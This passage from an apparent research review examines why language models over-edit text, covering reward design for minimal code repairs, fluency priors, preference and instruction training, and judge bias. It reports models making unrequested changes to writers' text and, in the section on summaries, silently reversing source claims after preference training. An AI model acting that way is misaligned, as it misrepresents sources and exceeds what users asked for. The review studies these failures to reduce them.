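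A working repair gets a reward of 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed repair gets −0.2. A working repair with an excess of 0.05 gets 0.05, while one with an excess of 0.19 gets −0.09. If its excess is above 0.3, a working repair gets less than a failed one.

The researchers tested each model on the kinds of bug in its training data and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `min` and `max`.

| Method | Success, familiar bugs | Excess, familiar bugs | Success, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding score |
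|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model was almost perfect on familiar bugs but repaired fewer than half of the programs with new ones. Its excess editing on new bugs was low, but this was measured only on successful repairs. Fine-tuning also nearly halved the model's general coding score, which was 32.6 before training. The models trained with DPO and reinforcement learning repaired about the same share of programs with new bugs, but the reinforcement learning model's excess editing was just over half that of the DPO model.

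The researchers also repeated the experiment with exactly one bug per program and included the untrained model:

| Method | Success | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.0% | −0.001 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 75.8% | 0.061 |
| DPO | 64.0% | 0.013 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 0.024 |

Reinforcement learning cut the excess by almost three quarters without reducing the success rate. DPO cut it further, but its success rate was about 10 percentage points lower than the untrained model's. Which of the two methods makes smaller edits therefore depends on the training and test data, but reinforcement learning gave the best combination of small edits and working code in both experiments.

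Rewarding only correctness did not discourage the model from changing code unnecessarily. When the researchers trained it this way, its excess on new bugs was 0.189 and its success rate was 73.5%. With the full reward, the excess was 0.050 and the success rate was 78.2%.

The training also led to smaller edits on real bugs in Java, although none of the training programs were written in Java. On bugs confined to one method, the model's excess fell from 0.114 before training to 0.060 after. The success rate stayed at about 7%, so this result covers few working repairs.

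### What may not carry over to prose

Researchers could insert errors into correct prose as they did with code, for example by changing *has* to *have*. Building a reward would be harder because prose has no equivalent of a program's tests, which check whether the code works however it is written. Developers would have to use a reference or a model's judgement instead. References leave out many good corrections, and a judge that favours fluent wording would reward some of the edits the training is supposed to prevent.

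The excess measure compares only the size of two changes, so it also relies on those tests to catch edits in the wrong place. *My brother has numerous friend at school* still contains an error, but its excess would be zero because it is as far from the learner's sentence as the correct version is. A bug left in code would probably make a test fail, but a reward for prose would need some other way to detect a remaining error.

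A reward for small edits would also barely penalise a one-word change that reverses the meaning of a sentence, such as an added *not*.

The poor result for supervised fine-tuning may also be specific to the code experiment. Staruch and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for grammar correction, and their model performed well on BEA-2019 and on CoNLL-2014, which has different essays and annotators. They trained on real learners' mistakes, which vary far more than a short list of inserted bugs. For grammar correction, having varied human corrections may matter more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning.

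## Why models over-edit

There are three main explanations for over-editing. The first is a model's fluency prior, its learned tendency to produce wording that is common and smooth in its training text. The second is preference training, in which judges may reward polish. The third is instruction tuning and vague requests, which may teach models that "fix" means "improve". The explanations differ on when over-editing should appear during training.

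### Likely wording displaces the writer's

When a model regenerates a text, the original makes copying likely, but the model's training favours whatever wording usually appears in such a place. A simple formula combines the two:

odds of copying = strength of copying × (probability of the writer's wording / probability of the alternative)

The probabilities are those the model would give without seeing the original. Suppose the strength of copying is 1,000, an invented figure:

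| Writer's wording compared with the alternative | Odds of copying | Chance of rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 times less likely | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 1,000 times less likely | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If a text has five phrases that are each 100 times less likely than an alternative, the chance that the model replaces at least one is 38%. On this account, models mostly replace unusual wording, which is often what makes a text sound like its author.

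Some correction systems build this balance in deliberately. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction*, extend a method that scores each possible correction like this:

score = log probability of the correction − distance from the original

The system penalises replacing a character with one that sounds the same by about 3.7 more than keeping it. With natural logarithms, this means the new sentence has to be about 40 times as probable as the old one before the system makes the change. An ordinary language model has no such fixed penalty and has to learn from training how strongly to favour copying.

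The fluency prior does not easily explain why a model would change *many friends* to *numerous friends*. *Many friends* is the more common phrase, so a preference for common wording should leave it unchanged. Sung and colleagues likewise found that models often replaced students' words with rarer ones. However, van Nuenen found that GPT-2 could predict rewritten personal stories more easily than the originals, even though the rewrites had a more varied vocabulary. The fluency prior may therefore favour predictable passages, such as those typical of formal prose, more than common individual words.

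### Judges reward polish

During preference training, a judge who sees a minimal correction next to a smoother version may choose the smoother one without checking whether the writer asked for the extra changes. A minimal correction can also look to the judge like little work.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. In the standard mathematics of preference training, a model trained all the way to the optimum changes its odds as follows:

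new odds of polishing = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here *p* is the share of comparisons that the polished version wins, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model polishes a phrase 9% of the time (odds of 1 to 10) and judges prefer the polished version 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, and the model polishes the phrase 85% of the time. With β at 0.5, it polishes the phrase only 18% of the time. Real training rarely reaches the optimum, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the change.

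Something similar does happen with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight preference in the data for longer responses. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), people preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time and responses with lists 69% of the time.

These preferences concern answers to general requests, where a longer response may contain more useful information. They can't easily explain the synonym swaps that Sung and colleagues observed, which barely changed the essays' length.

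### "Fix" comes to mean "improve"

If most editing examples in instruction tuning contain substantial changes, the model may learn to favor large edits. A request like "fix this" doesn't rule these out, because it doesn't specify whether awkward but correct wording should stay.

Some developers have deliberately selected for large changes. Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *RewriteLM*, trained Google models to rewrite passages in response to requests such as "make this more poetic". They discarded training examples in which the original and the rewrite differed less than expected, and they gave a reward of zero to rewrites that changed too little. This makes sense for rewriting, since returning a nearly unchanged text doesn't do what the user asked. But a model trained this way may also make large changes when someone asks for a correction.

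Instruction tuning could also weaken copying more generally. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that rewarding helpful and concise answers may lead models to summarise or restructure material they should reproduce exactly.

### What each explanation predicts

To separate the explanations, researchers could test the same model before and after each stage of training. A base model often doesn't understand "fix the grammar" as a request, so they would have to show it some examples of minimal corrections first. If only one explanation were right, the results should look like this:

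| Test | Fluency prior | Preference training | Instruction data and vague requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples | Already over-edits | Over-edits little | Over-edits little |
| After instruction tuning | Little change | Little change | Over-edits much more |
| After preference training | Little change | Over-edits much more | Little change |
| Reward-model scores for minimal and polished versions | No clear prediction | Polished version scores higher | No clear prediction |
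| Clear instruction to preserve wording | Helps partly | Helps partly | Removes most over-editing |

A reward model predicts which response a judge would prefer. A clear instruction should still have some effect after preference training, because judges also reward responses that follow instructions.

No controlled test of this kind seems to exist for prose, but researchers could run one with Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, two open model families with public versions from several stages of training. They could give each version the same examples, followed by sentences without errors, and count how many of those sentences it changes. For now, the evidence comes from related tasks.

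### Repeating a sentence with a mistake in it

The closest test asks models to copy text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest to find tasks at which larger models do worse. One winning entry has 7,344 prompts that begin with "Repeat the input" and give examples of sentences repeated exactly. Each prompt ends with a sentence for the model to repeat that contains something unusual, such as a typo. In one prompt, the model has to choose between *prios*, which is in the input, and *priors*, which would correct it. People who checked a sample agreed with the expected answer every time.

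Small models usually repeated the mistake, as instructed, while larger ones corrected it more often. These were base models, with no instruction tuning or preference training, and the request was clear and came with examples. The result therefore supports the fluency prior as an explanation, and this kind of unrequested correction can occur without later training or a vague request.

The trend was stronger in two series of tuned models, one that Anthropic trained with human feedback and one that OpenAI trained on model-written responses that people had rated highly. Tuning seems to have made the problem worse, but because human ratings shaped both series, the comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of raters' preferences. McKenzie and colleagues also didn't put the prompts into the dialogue format meant for Anthropic's tuned models, which may have affected the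 results.

The test covers only one word at a time, and the change it detects usually repairs a real mistake. A model that changes *prios* to *priors* might still leave the word *many* alone. Several model series also showed signs of recovering at the largest sizes. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), all the newer models tested on this task did better when they reasoned for longer.

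Tuned models also correct text when asked to do something else. Staruch and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct only to remove the extra spaces that grammar datasets put between words and punctuation, but it also made other changes in 6% to 8% of the sentences. The researchers checked 284 of the altered sentences from each of three datasets and judged 72% to 81% of the changes necessary, though they had not requested them. One change corrected *partyies*, an error that the human annotators had missed. The researchers did not run a base model on the same task, so it is unclear which stage of training caused the unrequested changes.

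Transcription errors also suggest a fluency prior. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered words in page images and asked models to transcribe the text. In a closer study of Qwen3-VL-4B, they highlighted a single word on each of 500 pages. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of cases when its inner letters were scrambled and 6.0% when some letters were replaced with similar-looking ones. It never did when the letters were random. A fluency prior would produce this pattern, since random letters don't resemble any likely word.

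The model gave the altered words more attention than the originals in several of its layers, so it hadn't simply overlooked them. But a strong language model doesn't have to rewrite what it reads. When 15 systems transcribed whole pages, none of Gemini 3 Flash's errors on scrambled words restored the original word, compared with 59% of the errors made by olmOCR, a model specialised in transcription. Lee and colleagues attribute rewriting to the strength of each system's language prior, but they infer that strength from the type of system, and these two models don't fit the pattern.

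### The same model at different stages

Shu and colleagues asked several models, all built on PaLM 2-S, to rewrite passages. They measured how much each model changed the text by dividing the edit distance by the length of the original.

| Training after the base model | Edit distance / original length |
|---|---|
| None | 1.22 |
| General instructions | 0.12 |
| Rewriting examples | 0.25 |
| Rewriting examples, then a general reward model | 0.27 |
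| Rewriting examples, then a reward model that also penalises small changes | 0.29 |

The base model had no examples to follow and often invented content instead of rewriting the passage, so its high figure mostly doesn't reflect over-editing. Among the tuned models, training on rewriting examples produced twice as much change as training on general instructions, while preference training added little. This supports the view that instruction data affects how much a model edits. But the users in this test had asked for rewriting, so they may have wanted the extra change.

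Two studies of Chinese correction compared base and tuned models, with different results. Zhou and colleagues found that base models worked better overall in their system and depended less on the wording of the prompt. In *EXCGEC* (2024), where models also explained their corrections, tuned models had slightly higher F0.5 scores than base models. Neither result measures over-editing alone, because missed errors and failed repairs also lower the scores. Zhou and colleagues' system also penalises distance from the original, which may hide a base model's tendency to over-edit.

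The clearest evidence that preference training can make a model less faithful comes from summaries. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether their main claim agreed with models' beliefs. They measured how much less often models reported the claim faithfully when it conflicted with those beliefs. The table shows this gap in percentage points before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO).

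| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The distortions also became harder to notice. On safety-related documents, the share of Tulu 3 70B's summaries that reversed the claim without indicating the change rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. When the researchers trained their own model through both stages, the gap was 9.7 points after instruction tuning and 21.8 after DPO, so instruction tuning accounted for a little under half of the final gap.

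Zahraei and colleagues also changed the preference data so that faithful summaries of unwelcome claims counted as the better responses. Repeating only the DPO stage with these pairs cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is direct evidence that preference data can affect faithfulness in either direction. However, a model may reverse a false medical claim because of safety training, which has little to do with a preference for smooth prose. The study doesn't show that preference training also causes stylistic edits, such as replacing *many* with *numerous*.

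### Where a model's style comes from

Research on free writing can show when a recognisable style appears, but it can't measure over-editing because there is no original text to preserve. Its results also disagree. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared four pairs of base and tuned models and found no statistically significant difference in how far their style diverged from human writing. This counts against later training as the source of the style, although four pairs may be too few to detect a real difference.

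Other studies point to instruction tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that different models' outputs are already very similar after that stage. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found the most stable signs of AI writing at this stage, but later stages added to them in some kinds of text, such as news articles. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), by contrast, cites work that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data. Different features of a model's style may come from different stages of training.

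In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) studies models' use of the long dash. Freeburg proposes that models learn to mark boundaries with dashes from Markdown, a simple system for formatting web text, and that later training strengthens or weakens the habit. Twelve tuned models from five companies wrote essays on up to ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and GPT-5.4 used 1.4, while the two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1.

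The only direct comparison of a base and a tuned model used Llama 3.1 8B. The base model produced 4 dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version produced none in 9,241. Markdown features, such as headings and lists, fell from 28 to 5. Tuning seems to have reduced both in this model, but the high dash rates in other companies' models suggest that it can also increase dash use.

The evidence for the change in dashes is thin. If both versions of Llama had the same tendency to use them, all four dashes would still fall in the base model's text about 5% of the time (0.47 to the power of 4). Freeburg also has no base model to compare with GPT-4.1 or Claude, so he infers that tuning increased their use of dashes. Freeburg acknowledges that the pattern reflects the combined effects of tuning, training text and other methods, which differ between companies. Dashes still matter for editing, because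 they increased more than any other marker that van Nuenen reported for personal stories.

### What judges and reward models prefer

If preference training causes over-editing, judges should prefer polished versions to minimal ones. Kobayashi and colleagues provide the best evidence that they do. Their judges rated experts' fluency edits far above the experts' minimal edits. But those judges were deciding what would improve the text, and they might have chosen differently if the writer had asked only for corrections.

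People don't always prefer a general model's output, however. In *CoEdIT* (2023), linguistic experts compared a small model trained specifically for editing with a much larger OpenAI model, considering fluency, accuracy and preservation of meaning. They preferred the small model's output for 64% of 50 inputs and the larger model's for 10%. The result isn't broken down by edit size, so it doesn't show whether the experts preferred smaller changes.

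Model judges may be more biased towards a model's wording. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) collected 4,729 comparisons of writing quality, most of them judged by experts. Leading language models agreed with these judgements only slightly more often than chance. They did especially badly when comparing a person's text with a model's, and tended to prefer the model's. One model preferred an AI version of a scene to the original by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature. A developer who used such a judge to compare edits could train a model to replace good human prose.

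This bias isn't inevitable. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their own reward models on paragraphs that professional writers had edited, and the best agreed with the benchmark's judgements 74% of the time. Zahraei and colleagues' results also suggest that reward models don't simply favour distortion. In their main comparison, the reward model for Tulu 3 preferred faithful summaries overall, but it did so less often on safety topics (78.6% of pairs), where the trained models were least faithful, than on subjective ones (97.4%). A second way of pairing the summaries gave conflicting results, so this evidence is not settled.

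None of these studies used a reward model to score both a minimal and a polished correction of the same text when the request was only to fix errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used a similar method, isolating individual surface features of responses. It found that preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, so human preferences for fluent edits can't establish how a reward model would score the two corrections.

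### Whether a clear instruction is enough

Vague requests do not seem to fully explain over-editing, since clear instructions can also reduce needed edits. A detailed prompt in Ukrainian came close to removing only the needless edits, but in English, Karpo and Chernodub found that a short instruction to make minimal edits also led every model to make fewer correct ones. The short instruction may have made the models edit less overall without specifying which edits the annotators wanted.

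Some habits persist even when a user names them. Freeburg tried three versions of an essay request on four models and counted the dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | No restriction | No Markdown | No Markdown or long dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 still used dashes when told not to, so a clear instruction doesn't always overcome a habit. But Claude Opus 4.6, which used dashes often, followed the instruction completely, so the strength of a habit only partly determines how easily a user can switch it off. A ban on one character is easier to follow than a request to preserve someone's voice.

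An instruction to be faithful can make a model less faithful. When Zahraei and colleagues told models to report a source without adding any knowledge, opinion or judgment, the median improvement across 15 models was 8.8 points, but five got worse. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out the disclaimer, and the model's reports became less faithful.

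### How the causes could work together

Over-editing doesn't require preference training. Some automatic post-editing systems, such as the Levenshtein Transformer trained only to translate, were already making translations worse before preference training was common, and they hadn't received general instruction tuning either. Other causes are therefore enough to produce over-editing, but they may not be the main causes in today's chat models, which differ from those systems.

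The most plausible account combines all three explanations. A base model already tends to produce likely wording. Instruction tuning trains it on how much change a request calls for, and preference training strengthens or weakens the resulting behaviour. As the earlier calculations show, if a fluency prior causes a model to rephrase an unusual phrase 9% of the time, preference training could make that rephrasing routine even if judges only slightly prefer polished text.

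The judges may also share the fluency prior. *Narrative Flattening* cites research arguing that human annotators systematically prefer familiar text. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models, which developers usually build from language models, slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives. A reward model could therefore reinforce its base model's usual wording even if the people who supplied the preference data did not prefer it.

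This account also explains why later training can reduce over-editing. Rewarding small repairs cut needless changes to code, and adding error-free sentences to the training data made grammar correction more precise. But an account in which training can either increase or reduce over-editing fits almost any result, a problem Freeburg acknowledges in the theory of dashes. Researchers could test the account more easily by measuring a model's over-editing before preference training, having its reward model score minimal and polished corrections, and using the difference in scores to predict how much the model will over-edit afterwards.
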